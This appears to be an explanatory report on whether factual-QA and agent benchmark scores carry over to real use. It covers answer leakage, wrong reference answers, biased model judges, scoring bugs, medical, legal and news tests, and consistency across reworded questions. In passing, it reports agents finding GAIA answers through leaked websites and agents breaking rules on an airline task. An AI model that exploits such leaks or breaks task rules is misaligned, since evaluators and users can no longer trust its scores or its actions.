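By their estimate, 47 percent of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, appear word for word or nearly so on the web along with their answers. A model may have memorised these in training, and a system with web search could simply find the page and copy the answer. Models were more accurate on the questions that appeared online. (Widely copied questions may also be easier, so leakage need not explain the whole difference.)

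Balepur and colleagues looked for giveaways by showing three models only the options. A model can pick the right option even when the question is not flawed. Given "soda can", "motor oil", "medicine" and "Styrofoam plates", it might infer that the question is about recycling, which takes real knowledge. Or it might pick the soda can because soda is the only drink. So they also asked the models to guess the question, and counted a shortcut only when the models chose the right option but guessed the question wrong.

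Badly written questions, by contrast, tended to lower accuracy. Repairs can also add new faults. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of a popular exam-style benchmark, added options that a language model wrote and that were meant to be wrong. Some were implausible, and others were correct. Balepur and colleagues' estimates are rough because they used language models to check the questions. The models' judgments matched a person's on 71 percent of the contamination checks and about 81 percent of the others.

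A language model used as a judge can also inflate scores. Kim and colleagues took the most accurate model from each of several companies and used its answers as the answer key for all the other models. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated more accurate ones.

Suppose a judge model marks answers correct when they match its own, and it gets 10 of 100 questions wrong. A weaker model gets 20 wrong, including 8 of the judge's 10, and on 6 of those it gives the same wrong answer as the judge. Both are right on 78 questions and they agree on 6 wrong answers, so the weaker model scores 84 percent instead of 80. A stronger model gets only 4 wrong, including 3 of the judge's 10, and on 2 of those it agrees with the judge. It scores 91 percent instead of 96, because the judge rejects its correct answers to the other 7 questions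 the judge got wrong. The measured gap between the two models is 7 points, while the real gap is 16.

The problem is less serious when the judge can see a reliable reference answer, as the graders of SimpleQA can. The judge then only has to decide whether the system's answer means the same thing as the reference, though this can still be difficult if the system's answer is hedged. Haas and colleagues had the original SimpleQA grader mark the same answers ten times, at a setting that made its output more random, and found it least consistent on answers that hedged, added information or gave approximate numbers.

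### The scoring software

A published benchmark score usually comes from a program that sends the model the questions, cuts off long answers, extracts the final choice and adds up the results. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited this software for eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions in total. They ran ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and identified 15 ways the set-up could change a score without any change to the model.

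The largest effects come from simple bugs. One benchmark's software stopped a model's output at the first line break. Qwen3.6 reasons before it answers, so the software cut it off before it answered. Letting it finish raised its score by 85.9 percentage points. Anyone who reads the raw output can easily spot such a bug, but a buyer who sees only the leaderboard would conclude that the model can't answer security questions.

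Changing the rule for extracting answers moved a typical affected model's score by 1.3 points, although the largest shift was 79.7 points. Even small shifts can change a ranking. When Berriche and colleagues ran all the benchmarks under common settings, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. Others might reasonably choose different common settings, so the new rankings are not the only correct ones.

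### Could a careful person answer everything?

The expert who checked SPAGHETTI's answers came close to doing what Christmann and Weikum had in mind. The expert worked carefully through 100 trivia questions, with the whole web to search, and found only three that were unanswerable as written. This supports Christmann and Weikum's belief, although nobody else checked the expert's answers, and having the system's answers to hand makes the job easier.

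The crowdworkers who wrote CompMix could also use open sources, but at least four of their answers in that sample were wrong. They were paid to work quickly, so they are a poor stand-in for a smart person with no time limit. SimpleQA was built more carefully, with source pages from at least two people for every question, yet Haas and colleagues still had to drop 12 percent of the questions they checked for conflicts. The workers who built *MoNaCo* could not answer 4.5 percent of its smaller questions from Wikipedia.

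For database questions the belief looks much weaker. People wrote BIRD's reference queries independently of one another, and experts then reviewed them. A later team of SQL experts found faults in 161 of 498 questions. Jin and Zhu then checked the same 498 and found faults in about 263. So specialists who had direct access to the data and were looking for mistakes apparently missed more than a third of the faulty questions. Unlimited time might have helped, but people also misread column names and don't always know that "K-12" includes kindergarten.

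OpenAI built BrowseComp from questions whose answers are hard to find on the web but easy to check, and people failed many of them. This doesn't directly contradict Christmann and Weikum, because their claim covers only trivia, and a person who gives up on a search might have succeeded with more time. But a system's failure on such a question is not evidence that a person would have done better.

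The belief seems to hold for short questions about one clearly identified subject, when a public page states the answer and the answer doesn't change. Systems with search also do very well on these questions. Haas and colleagues report "near perfect performance" on SimpleQA Verified when models can use tools such as search, though they give no figure. Part of that success comes from how they built the test, since they used models with search to decide which questions had reliable answers. Even so, the gap between systems and careful people on simple trivia is probably much smaller than the QUASAR scores suggest. People also make plenty of mistakes on questions that need many records or specialist definitions, and a fair comparison would have to measure the errors of both people and systems.

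### What a deployer can check

McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, studied 26 benchmarks from the point of view of someone deciding whether to use a model. They listed 57 ways in which a benchmark could mislead that person and 196 precautions against them, and sorted the problems into five groups. A company choosing a question-answering system could turn the groups into questions for its supplier:

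| Group | What to ask |
|---|---|
| Correctness | Who checked the reference answers, and against what? |
| Comprehensiveness | Do the questions resemble the ones our staff ask? |
| Consistency | How much does the score change with a different prompt or scoring program? |
| Longevity | Could the developer have trained on the questions, or run the test until the score looked good? |
| Intelligibility | What exactly counts as an error? |

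BenchRisk, a system for scoring benchmarks, starts from the assumption that every problem will occur. It then adds points for each precaution, according to how much it reduces the likelihood or severity of a problem. For example, AILuminate, a safety benchmark, gains points because developers can't run it as often as they like, but WinoGrande, a common-sense test, gets no points for this precaution. All 26 benchmarks carried significant risk in at least one group of problems.

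Experts assign the points using their own judgment. When five of the researchers separately scored the same benchmark, all five agreed on 117 of the 196 precautions. A high score also shows only that the benchmark's makers took precautions, and doesn't measure how many of the reference answers are wrong.

Finding out how much of the measured error comes from the benchmark requires looking answers up. Disagreement between models and the reference is an easy way to choose which questions to check, but it doesn't reliably show which answer is right. Berriche and colleagues used an automated checker with web search on 998 questions where most models disagreed with the reference. The checker confirmed an error in the reference for 24 percent of them and found the reference correct for 65 percent.

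A deployer who checks a sample of answers by hand should include some that the benchmark marked correct. Checking only the apparent errors can raise a system's score but never lower it, because it misses cases where the system's answer matches a wrong reference answer.

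## Do benchmark scores carry over to real use?

A benchmark score predicts how well a system will do at work only if the benchmark resembles the work. The two can differ in four ways:

- The mix of questions is different. If a firm's staff ask more hard questions than the benchmark contains, the average falls.
- The sources are different. A system that searches Wikipedia well may do badly on emails, tickets and spreadsheets.
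- The users are different from the people who wrote the test questions. They leave out details, choose other words or misread the answer.
- The standard is stricter. A benchmark may accept a correct name, while an auditor also wants to see where it came from.

Few organisations publish error rates from systems in daily use, so most of the evidence comes from tests that imitate work. Two studies come closer to real use. In one, members of the public asked chatbots for medical advice, and in the other, journalists graded consumer chatbots' answers to questions about the news.

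### Company records

Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob (2023) ran an early test on business data in *A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs*. They thought that public text-to-SQL benchmarks such as Spider left out the complicated databases that companies have. They took 13 tables from a standard insurance data model, wrote 43 questions and had GPT-4 translate them into SQL. GPT-4 was right 16.7 percent of the time, and never when a question needed more than four tables. One question, about the total loss on each policy, requires adding up four kinds of payment and reserve from nine tables. The researchers listed all four kinds in the question, which a manager probably wouldn't do.

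GPT-4 scored much higher, at 54.2 percent, when it queried a knowledge graph, a version of the data that links tables and columns to business concepts such as "claim" and "policy". All three researchers worked for data.world, whose software ran the knowledge graph. They used a bare prompt and a 2023 model, so these scores are weak evidence of how well current systems would do.

*EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.4, on messages, emails, meeting transcripts and support tickets. Companies can't release such material, so a language model wrote about 500,000 documents for an invented software firm. The researchers misfiled some and added near-copies with altered facts. They compared three ways of searching: BM25, embedding search (which turns texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings are close together), and an agent that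 explores the folders with command-line tools. GPT-5.4 both wrote and graded the answers.

| Type of question (percent correct) | BM25 | Embedding search | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, one document (175) | 79.4 | 50.3 | 65.7 |
| Roundabout wording (125) | 44.8 | 32.8 | 42.4 |
| Several documents from one project (40) | 60.0 | 52.5 | 37.5 |
| Documents that contradict each other (20) | 90.0 | 60.0 | 80.0 |
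| Every relevant document needed (20) | 40.0 | 40.0 | 35.0 |
| Answer not in the collection (20) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| All 500 questions | 68.8 | 51.4 | 60.6 |

The wording of the questions greatly affected accuracy. With BM25, the system got 79.4 percent of the basic questions right but only 44.8 percent of those that described their subject indirectly. If staff worded the basic questions indirectly too, and the system did equally badly on them, its overall score would fall from 68.8 to about 57 percent. Embedding search did even worse, although it is meant to handle differences in wording, possibly because embedding models are trained on public text, which contains few of a company's project codenames and internal abbreviations.

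Scattered information caused more trouble than conflicting information. BM25 led to a correct answer on 18 of the 20 questions where documents contradicted each other, but on only 8 of the 20 that needed every relevant document. All three systems also recognised every question that the documents could not answer. (With only 20 such questions, a perfect score is still compatible with a true rate of about 83 percent.)

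The best system depends on the standard. BM25 is best if an answer only has to agree broadly with the reference. But its answers contained 56.0 percent of the facts they should have, compared with 61.1 percent for the agent, so a user who needs complete answers might prefer the agent.

The invented firm is tidier than a real one in some ways. For example, its chat threads stay on topic, without misunderstandings. Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues compared its documents with those of Onyx, the software company where most of them work. In both collections, a typical document was equally similar to its closest matches, and much more so than in a sample of web pages. This similarity makes company search harder, because many wrong documents look like the right one.

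Many older benchmarks give the model the page that contains the answer, so they don't test whether the system can find it. *T²-RAGBench* (Strich, Isgorur and colleagues, 2025) measured how much difference that makes, using 23,088 questions about companies' financial reports. Llama 3.3 answered 72.7 percent correctly when given the right document, but 40.9 percent when it had to rely on the best of six search methods to find it among thousands. QwQ-32B dropped from 73.7 to 41.0 percent.

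Both models are old, but newer ones have the same problem. *LakeQuest* (Solodko, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on questions about AI models and datasets, using more than a million descriptions from the Hugging Face website. GPT-5 answered 98.7 percent correctly when given the right evidence, but between 12 and 38 percent, depending on the type of question, when given five passages from an ordinary search. A more persistent search would probably do better.

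Strich and colleagues also had to rewrite the financial questions before using them to test search, because most made sense only to someone already looking at the right page. Financial experts reviewed a sample of the original questions and judged that only 11.8 percent had a single answer without seeing that page. A language model added details such as the company's name and the year. Employees often leave these details out, so 41 percent may be too optimistic for real use.

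The scoring also accepts errors that an accountant would not. It allows answers to be off by up to 1 percent and ignores minus signs and powers of ten, so if the right answer is a loss of $5 million, a profit of $5 billion counts as correct.

Questions about company policy require a system to apply a rule to a particular case. For example, one question in *LakeQuest* is whether a wire transfer needs a manager's approval. The system must find the rule (transfers over $15,000 from a certain type of account need approval), the amount ($18,500) and the customer's account type. GPT-5, using a search method called XMODE, found at least 85 percent of the relevant policies for seven of nine bank roles, but its accuracy ranged from 44 to 70 percent across all nine.

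For four of the roles, GPT-5 did better without documents than with either search method Solodko and colleagues tried. On the financial planner's questions, it got 88 percent right from general knowledge and 65 percent with XMODE. Some of these questions are evidently easy to guess, and a guessed answer is no use to a bank that has to justify its decisions. The study's bank and customers were invented, so scores might differ on a real bank's records.

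### Requests that need a question back

Benchmark writers try to include all the information a system needs to answer a question. People at work often leave some of it out because they take their own definitions for granted. For example, the answer to "How many active customers do we have?" depends on whether "active" means a purchase this month or this year.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *FDE-Bench*, using 49 real customer projects that had each taken engineers more than a month. In one, the customer wanted each warehouse stack to hold "one product type" but didn't mention that two batches of the same product also counted as a mixture. The AI agents could question a simulated customer, a language model that had the full requirements. They then had up to 12 hours to produce a solution, which scored 1.0 if it was as good as the one the customer had accepted and 0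 if it broke a hard rule.

The best of 18 combinations of model and software averaged 0.551, and about a fifth of all runs scored zero. A smaller experiment on 20 of the projects shows the effect of missing information most clearly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using the company's Codex software, averaged 0.20 with only the request and the data, 0.60 when it could ask questions, and 0.79 when given all the requirements at the start. A test that supplies complete requirements would therefore greatly overstate how well the same agent handles the customer's original request.

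An agent that gets most of the information it is missing may still score far below one that gets all of it. On four projects, Li and colleagues gave the agent a random part of the missing information. Its average score was 0.06 with none of it, 0.35 with half and 0.87 with all of it, and half of the improvement came from the last quarter of the information. Agents also failed to use what they had asked about. In a retail project, GPT-6 Astra asked whether shops had to use local stock before ordering from a supplier. It then planned to order an item from a supplier while the local warehouse still had 327 units.

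These tasks involve planning and prediction, so their scores don't carry over to question answering. Question answering also requires unstated definitions, though a simple question usually depends on fewer of them than a warehouse plan does.

### Medical advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest comparison between a model tested alone and the same model used by people. Doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions ranging from hay fever to bleeding around the brain. The researchers gave them to 1,298 people in the UK, who had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Three groups each consulted one model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web. A control group used whatever they would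 normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User names one at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

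The models lost part of their advantage during the conversation because they no longer had the full scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts and found that 16 users began with only part of the relevant information. Nine of them never added more symptoms.

The larger loss came afterwards, when users left out the relevant conditions that the model had mentioned. In about a third of cases, the model mentioned at least one but the user's final answer included none. The models contributed to the problem, because they suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation and only 34 percent of these were relevant. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 39 percent were relevant, so users were little better than chance at picking out the right suggestions.

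People in the control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition, which implies that a little under half of them did. The chatbots made less difference to what people decided to do. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3 percent of the time, but people using them did so at most 44.2 percent of the time, about as often as the control group. This result is arguably more important, since a patient doesn't need to name the disease to call an ambulance.

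Two common kinds of test failed to predict these results. The models usually scored above the 60 percent pass mark on 236 exam questions from the MedQA benchmark about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored over 80 percent on questions about a condition, while fewer than 20 percent of its users got the matching scenario right. The researchers also replaced the users with GPT-4o, instructed to act as a patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, but they did poorly on different scenarios than real people did.

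The study is limited because its participants weren't ill, earned £2.25 each, and used models from 2024. A newer model might ask better questions or give a clearer recommendation. But newer models may still ask too few questions. In *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of how models advise patients, 11 models, including GPT-5.5, often recommended non-urgent care when they should have asked for more information. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that the usual benchmarks can't detect this failure because they start from cases that someone has already put into clinical form.

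Models with nearly the same accuracy can behave very differently when a case is unclear. *PSEBench* (2026) tests whether models can sort reports of patient safety incidents. GPT-5.5 reached the right verdict 97.8 percent of the time and GPT-5 did so 97.0 percent of the time, but GPT-5.5 scored 66.5 for passing ambiguous cases on to a person, while GPT-5 scored 7.8. A hospital that compared only the verdicts would miss this difference.

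More realistic tests can also mislead. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) attributes some reported failures of consumer health chatbots to how researchers set up the test.

### Legal research

Magesh and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free*, tested commercial tools that answer lawyers' questions by searching a legal database. Some providers had promised citations free of hallucinations. The researchers asked the tools more than 200 questions and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated between 17 and 33 percent of the time.

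According to LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024), Lexis+ AI answered 65 percent of the questions correctly and hallucinated on 17 percent, while Thomson Reuters' Westlaw tool answered 42 percent correctly and hallucinated on 33 percent. The remaining responses, 18 percent for Lexis+ AI and 25 percent for the Westlaw tool, were neither correct nor hallucinated.

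The study compared the tools with their makers' promises, not with earlier test scores, so its results show that the advertising was wrong but not that a benchmark misled anyone. The results are also out of date. According to LLRX, a website about legal research, the tests took place before LexisNexis released Protégé in January 2025 and Thomson Reuters released a new version of CoCounsel that August.

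A later test by the evaluation company Vals AI had more favourable results. It compared three legal AI products and ChatGPT with lawyers on traditional research questions. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the AI systems matched or exceeded the lawyers' accuracy. The test didn't include the Lexis and Westlaw tools, so it can't show whether those have improved. A system can also score higher than lawyers and still make many errors. Rayan Krishnan, who runs Vals AI, says in *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds* that at 70 percent accuracy, human input on the other 30 percent is still very valuable.

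### Research papers and drug data

Scientists often need to combine what a paper says with values from a table. *LakeQuest* tests this with 3,304 drug questions whose answers come from published research and tables in DrugBank, a reference database. GPT-5 answered them from memory and with two methods, XMODE and RESP, that can search several times before answering.

| Where the answer is (percent correct) | From memory | XMODE | RESP |
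|---|---|---|---|
| One text passage | 45 | 97 | 99 |
| Several text passages | 57 | 86 | 86 |
| A passage and a table | 47 | 66 | 79 |
| One table | 25 | 60 | 65 |
| Several tables | 32 | 44 | 51 |

A laboratory that tested the system on single passages would expect it to be almost perfect. If its chemists then asked mainly about tables, at least a third of the answers would be wrong. On questions that need both text and a table, XMODE retrieved the right table 98 percent of the time but answered only 66 percent correctly, so search isn't the main obstacle for these questions.

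Solodko and colleagues also gave GPT-5 all the right evidence for the drug questions, and it answered 62.5 percent correctly. Both search methods averaged higher than that across the five question types, so this experiment probably used a different mix of questions or a different set-up. The result still suggests that better search alone won't solve the problem.

GPT-5 wrote the questions, answered them and graded the answers, so it may have had an advantage. Paid online workers checked the questions and reference answers, but they only had to judge whether the evidence supported each answer. The benchmark doesn't show whether a pharmacologist would consider the questions worth asking.

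### News

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested how chatbots answer questions about the news. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions selected from ones their audiences had asked. Journalists graded 2,709 answers from May and June 2025 and found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of them.

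That figure covers more than factual errors. The journalists judged accuracy, but also whether the cited sources supported the answer and whether the answer separated opinion from fact, avoided editorialising and gave enough context. Sourcing was the most common significant problem, affecting 31 percent of answers, while 20 percent had a significant problem with accuracy. For example, when Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini relied on a satirical radio programme and linked to an unrelated newspaper video.

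Gemini also raised the overall figure considerably. It had significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, compared with 30 to 37 percent for the other three chatbots. Without Gemini, the overall figure would have been about 34 percent. Each question also included an instruction to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, an extra demand that most users don't make.

The type of question mattered too. Not counting problems with sources, journalists found significant faults in 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and in 48 percent of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" Most factual benchmarks consist of questions like the one about the World Cup. The trade war question has no single agreed answer, and the facts were changing weekly.

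The EBU said in October 2025 that it was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly, but it doesn't seem to have published a second international round. A smaller test from August 2026 dealt with propaganda instead. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, reports that the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, put 30 questions based on propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots were more likely than the search engines to challenge the false claims. But Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, finds that chatbots can get their facts right and still lend support to conspiracy theories through poor judgement and missing context, which a benchmark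 that checks only the facts would miss.

### Where scores did carry over

Some benchmark results have carried over fairly well to real use. Search often reduces errors in tests on public questions, and Magesh and colleagues found that on lawyers' questions, too, legal tools with search hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a legal database. Models with search do almost perfectly on SimpleQA Verified, and GPT-5 did almost as well on drug questions that a single passage could answer.

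Overall factual accuracy also looks similar on benchmarks and in real use when the standards are similar. Significant accuracy problems appeared in 20 percent of the news answers, and a few months later Google's AI Overviews got 15 percent of SimpleQA questions wrong. Overviews also did about as well on the physicians' general check for false information as on SimpleQA.

Progress on benchmarks also seems to carry over to real use. The BBC had run an earlier round of the news test on its own, and the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51 to 37 percent between its two rounds, while benchmark scores were rising. Better models may not explain all of the improvement, because the BBC revised its method and questions between the rounds.

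These comparisons involve different products and different questions, so some of the agreement may be coincidence. To choose between systems, a buyer needs to know whether the one with the higher test score also does better in use. The medical study allows a small check of this, because it tested the same three models alone and in conversation with real people. Command R+ did worst alone but mentioned a relevant condition most often in the conversations. The margins of error for the conversations overlap, so Command R+ may not be better with users. But the scores from the solo test would not have helped a health service choose among the three.

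## Does a system that answers correctly once do so every time?

Researchers usually ask a system each benchmark question once, in one wording. The score therefore doesn't measure consistency, which is whether the system gives the same correct answer when someone repeats or rewords the question. Language models normally generate text partly at random, so two employees who ask for the same contract date may get different answers.

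Evaluators who repeat a test mostly want a steadier average. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) notes that in fall 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran AIME25, a 30-question maths test, ten times, but ran MMLU-Pro, which has over 12,000 questions, only once. But repetition steadies the average only a little. Zhou and Wen (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems and estimated that no number of repeats would narrow a score's margin of error by more than 23 percent. Two or three runs were enough, however, to estimate how much a model's results vary from run to run, which is impossible with a single run.

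### Right once or right every time

Suppose a system answers a question correctly with probability a on each try, and the tries are independent. Over k tries:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − a)^k

chance of success every time = a^k

Averaging these chances over all the questions gives two scores for a benchmark, which researchers call pass@k and pass^k. (The chance of a flawless report has the same form, but a report combines answers to different questions.)

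Suppose two systems both score 90 percent. One has fixed errors, meaning it is always right on 90 percent of the questions and always wrong on the rest. The other has scattered errors, meaning it is right nine times in ten on every question.

| Share of questions | Fixed errors | Scattered errors |
|---|---|---|
| Right on a single try | 90% | 90% |
| Right on all ten tries | 90% | 35% |
| Right on at least one of ten tries | 90% | almost 100% |
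| Right by majority vote over three tries | 90% | 97% |
| Two tries disagree | 0% | 18% |

Suppose a system with fixed errors and one with scattered errors each get about 100 questions wrong on a test of 1,000. If the testers repeat the test, the fixed-error system misses the same 100. The testers can look for what those questions have in common, such as dates or figures from tables, and send similar questions to a person. The scattered-error system also misses about 100 again, but only about 10 of them are the same. Its developers can't predict which questions it will get wrong, and a question it answered correctly in testing may get a wrong answer when a user asks it.

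Fixed errors are easier to manage when people act on a single answer, if the test questions resemble the ones people ask. They also make it more likely that two customers with the same claim get the same decision. Scattered errors are preferable when someone can ask several times and take the most common answer, or can easily check each answer and try again. Asking again is useless when errors are fixed, because the system repeats its wrong answer. A user could easily mistake that consistency for correctness.

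Real systems fall between always failing the same tasks and being equally likely to fail any task. *GardenBench* (2026) cites an agent that succeeded on 60 percent of tasks in a single run but on only 25 percent in all eight runs. The eight-run figure would have been 60 percent if the agent had always failed the same tasks, and 1.7 percent if every attempt had an independent 60 percent chance of success.

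### Rewording the question

Users rarely repeat a question word for word. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded factual and mathematical questions for 13 models. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 points, but for some models the grade changed on more than a fifth of the questions. On SimpleQA, GPT-3.5 answered 9.1 percent of the questions correctly in the original wording and 6.8 percent by majority across the wordings, but the grade changed on 21.8 percent. Switches to or from a correct answer can explain at most 15.9 points of that (9.1 + 6.8), so in the other cases the model must have switched between a wrong answer and no answer.

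In October 2026, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues from the same group published a more detailed method in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*. They had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite each question with a different structure or tone, then discarded rewrites that shared more than 80 percent of their words with the original. Two other language models both had to classify the meaning as unchanged, and a third model checked that the original and the rewrite implied each other. People who judged 1,072 pairs of questions agreed with this procedure 97 to 98 percent of the time. The researchers kept only questions with at least five valid wordings.

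A question's *accessibility* is the share of its wordings that a model answers correctly. If a model gets six of eight wordings right, the question's accessibility is 0.75. The values for all the questions in a benchmark make up the model's accessibility profile.

A *reliability curve* displays the profile by plotting, for each level of accessibility from 0 to 1, the share of questions that reach at least that level. The left end is the share the model gets right in at least one wording, and the right end is the share it gets right in every wording. The area under the curve equals average accuracy across wordings. If the tries in the example above were different wordings, both systems would have an area of 0.9, but the fixed-error system's curve would be flat at 90 percent, while the scattered-error system's would stay at 100 percent up to an accessibility of 0.9 and then drop to zero.

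| Benchmark (percent of questions, median model) | Right in original wording | Right in every wording | Right in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, obscure facts | 2.9 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 49.3 | 18.5 | 76.6 |
| MMLU, exam questions | 70.6 | 46.1 | 87.2 |
| BFCL, use of software tools | 74.2 | 58.2 | 84.1 |
| MATH-500, competition maths | 84.0 | 68.9 | 93.4 |
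| GSM8K, school maths | 93.8 | 77.8 | 97.8 |

Even on school maths, where the median model scored above 90 percent, it got more than a fifth of the problems wrong in at least one wording.

Faghih and colleagues then compared 118 pairs of models whose average accuracy across wordings differed by at most 2 points. For each model, they estimated the share of questions it would get right in at least one of five wordings and the share it would get right in all five. In 62 of the pairs (53 percent), the model that scored higher on one measure scored lower on the other.

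One model can lead another when a single correct answer is enough, yet trail it when every answer must be correct. With two tries, the chance of at least one success and the chance of two successes always add up to twice the average accuracy, so if two models have the same average, a lead on one measure means an equal deficit on the other. Most of the observed reversals were small. Both gaps exceeded 2 points in only 11 pairs of models, and in 8 of those both gaps were statistically significant. Some differences were still large enough to affect a purchase. On MMLU, Llama 3 8B led Llama 3.1 8B by 10.0 points when a model had to answer all five wordings of a question correctly, and trailed it by 9.3 when one correct answer was enough.

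A buyer who compares ordinary accuracy scores can also choose the less consistent model. In 40 of 164 pairs of models within 3 points of each other in accuracy, the more accurate model had fewer questions that it got right in every wording. The difference was significant in 16 of those 40 pairs.

Repeating a question in the same words is a weaker test of consistency than rewording it. In a smaller experiment with four models, answers disagreed more often when the question was reworded than when it was repeated in 11 of 12 comparisons. On TruthfulQA, two answers from Qwen3 8B disagreed 6.6 percent of the time when the researchers repeated a question and 17.2 percent when they reworded it. A supplier who only repeats the original questions will therefore overstate how consistent its system is for real users.

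An upgrade can raise accuracy but lower consistency. Turning on Qwen3 8B's reasoning mode raised its accuracy on MMLU by 6.2 points but lowered the share of questions it got right in every wording by 4.4 points. On school maths, by contrast, reasoning raised that share more than it raised accuracy for all six sizes of Qwen3.

Most of the models in this study are small or old, and none of them searched for evidence. The comparison of pairs left out SimpleQA, the closest match to the factual questions in this field, because the models answered too few of its questions correctly. Machine-written rewordings are more careful than real questions, in which people leave things out, so they may understate how often a rewording leads to a wrong answer. Rewordings chosen for their difficulty would overstate it. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) trains a model to find rewordings that cause failures, and many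 questions that were originally answered correctly are answered wrongly in at least one of five rewordings.

Testing for consistency does not have to require more queries than an ordinary test. On the four benchmarks with at least 600 questions, Faghih and colleagues could estimate the main measures about as well as accuracy by asking half of the questions in two wordings each.

### Two years of AI agents

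*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studies consistency as one part of reliability. It tests agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from early 2024 models such as GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash from 2026.

Rabanser and colleagues tested the agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, an agent serves a simulated airline customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. They used only the 26 airline tasks that earlier researchers had found to be free of errors. They ran each task five times and turned off the models' deliberate randomness where they could. Even with that randomness off, results can vary, partly because the load on a provider's servers affects how the computers round numbers.

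They borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and divided them into twelve measures. Several have a counterpart in question answering:

| Dimension | What the agent tests measured | Counterpart in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs had the same outcome, took similar steps and used similar resources | The same correct answer each time, from the same sources |
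| Robustness | How much accuracy fell after tool failures, changed data formats or reworded instructions | Correct answers when a search times out, a document has a new layout or a user rewords the question |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matched success and separated successes from failures | Knowing which answers to doubt |
| Safety | How often agents broke rules, and how much harm that could do | How much harm a wrong answer could do |

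Consistency and robustness have the closest counterparts in question answering, especially on GAIA, whose easiest tasks are simple lookups. Safety carries over least, because a system that only answers questions can't issue a refund by mistake. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) also treats the four dimensions as broadly relevant. For systems that act or keep a memory, it adds the ability to recover from errors.

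If an agent succeeds in a fraction p of its runs on a task, its outcome consistency is (2p − 1)². Over five runs, five successes score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the formula measures whether the agent gets the same outcome each time, even if it always fails. The overall reliability score averages consistency, predictability and robustness. Safety is kept separate because averaging it in could hide a rare disaster.

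Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose substantially. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Recent models' confidence matched their results better, and they broke fewer rules, but their consistency improved little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

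Whether the gains in reliability count as small depends partly on how they are measured. In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which averages the two benchmarks, the least accurate agent completes 16.7 percent of tasks and scores 0.69 for reliability, while the most accurate completes 80.0 percent and scores 0.85. This rise is modest but halves the distance to a perfect score of 1. The four most accurate agents also have the highest outcome consistency, at 0.81 to 0.87, compared with 0.55 to 0.80 for the other eleven. However, a more accurate agent is not always more consistent. GPT-5.5 completes 71.1 percent of tasks, but its outcome consistency is 0.71, below the 0.80 of the least accurate agent, which probably scores higher because it fails many tasks every time.

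### Criticism of the measures

The first version of the study miscalculated outcome consistency. Its formula gave a score of zero to any task on which the five runs were not unanimous, so four successes in five counted the same as three. Readers noticed the error and the final version corrects it, so the range of 30 to 75 percent in *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's article about the first version, is out of date. The researchers also closed three leaks through which agents could find GAIA's answers, including websites that listed them.

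A review on PREreview, a site for open reviews of research, objects to the equal weighting of the dimensions in the paper's first version, since a bank and a research assistant have different priorities. It also questions using an AI judge to assess harm and relying on agents' own statements about their confidence. Rabanser and colleagues accept that the weights are a choice and advise users to look at the individual measures.

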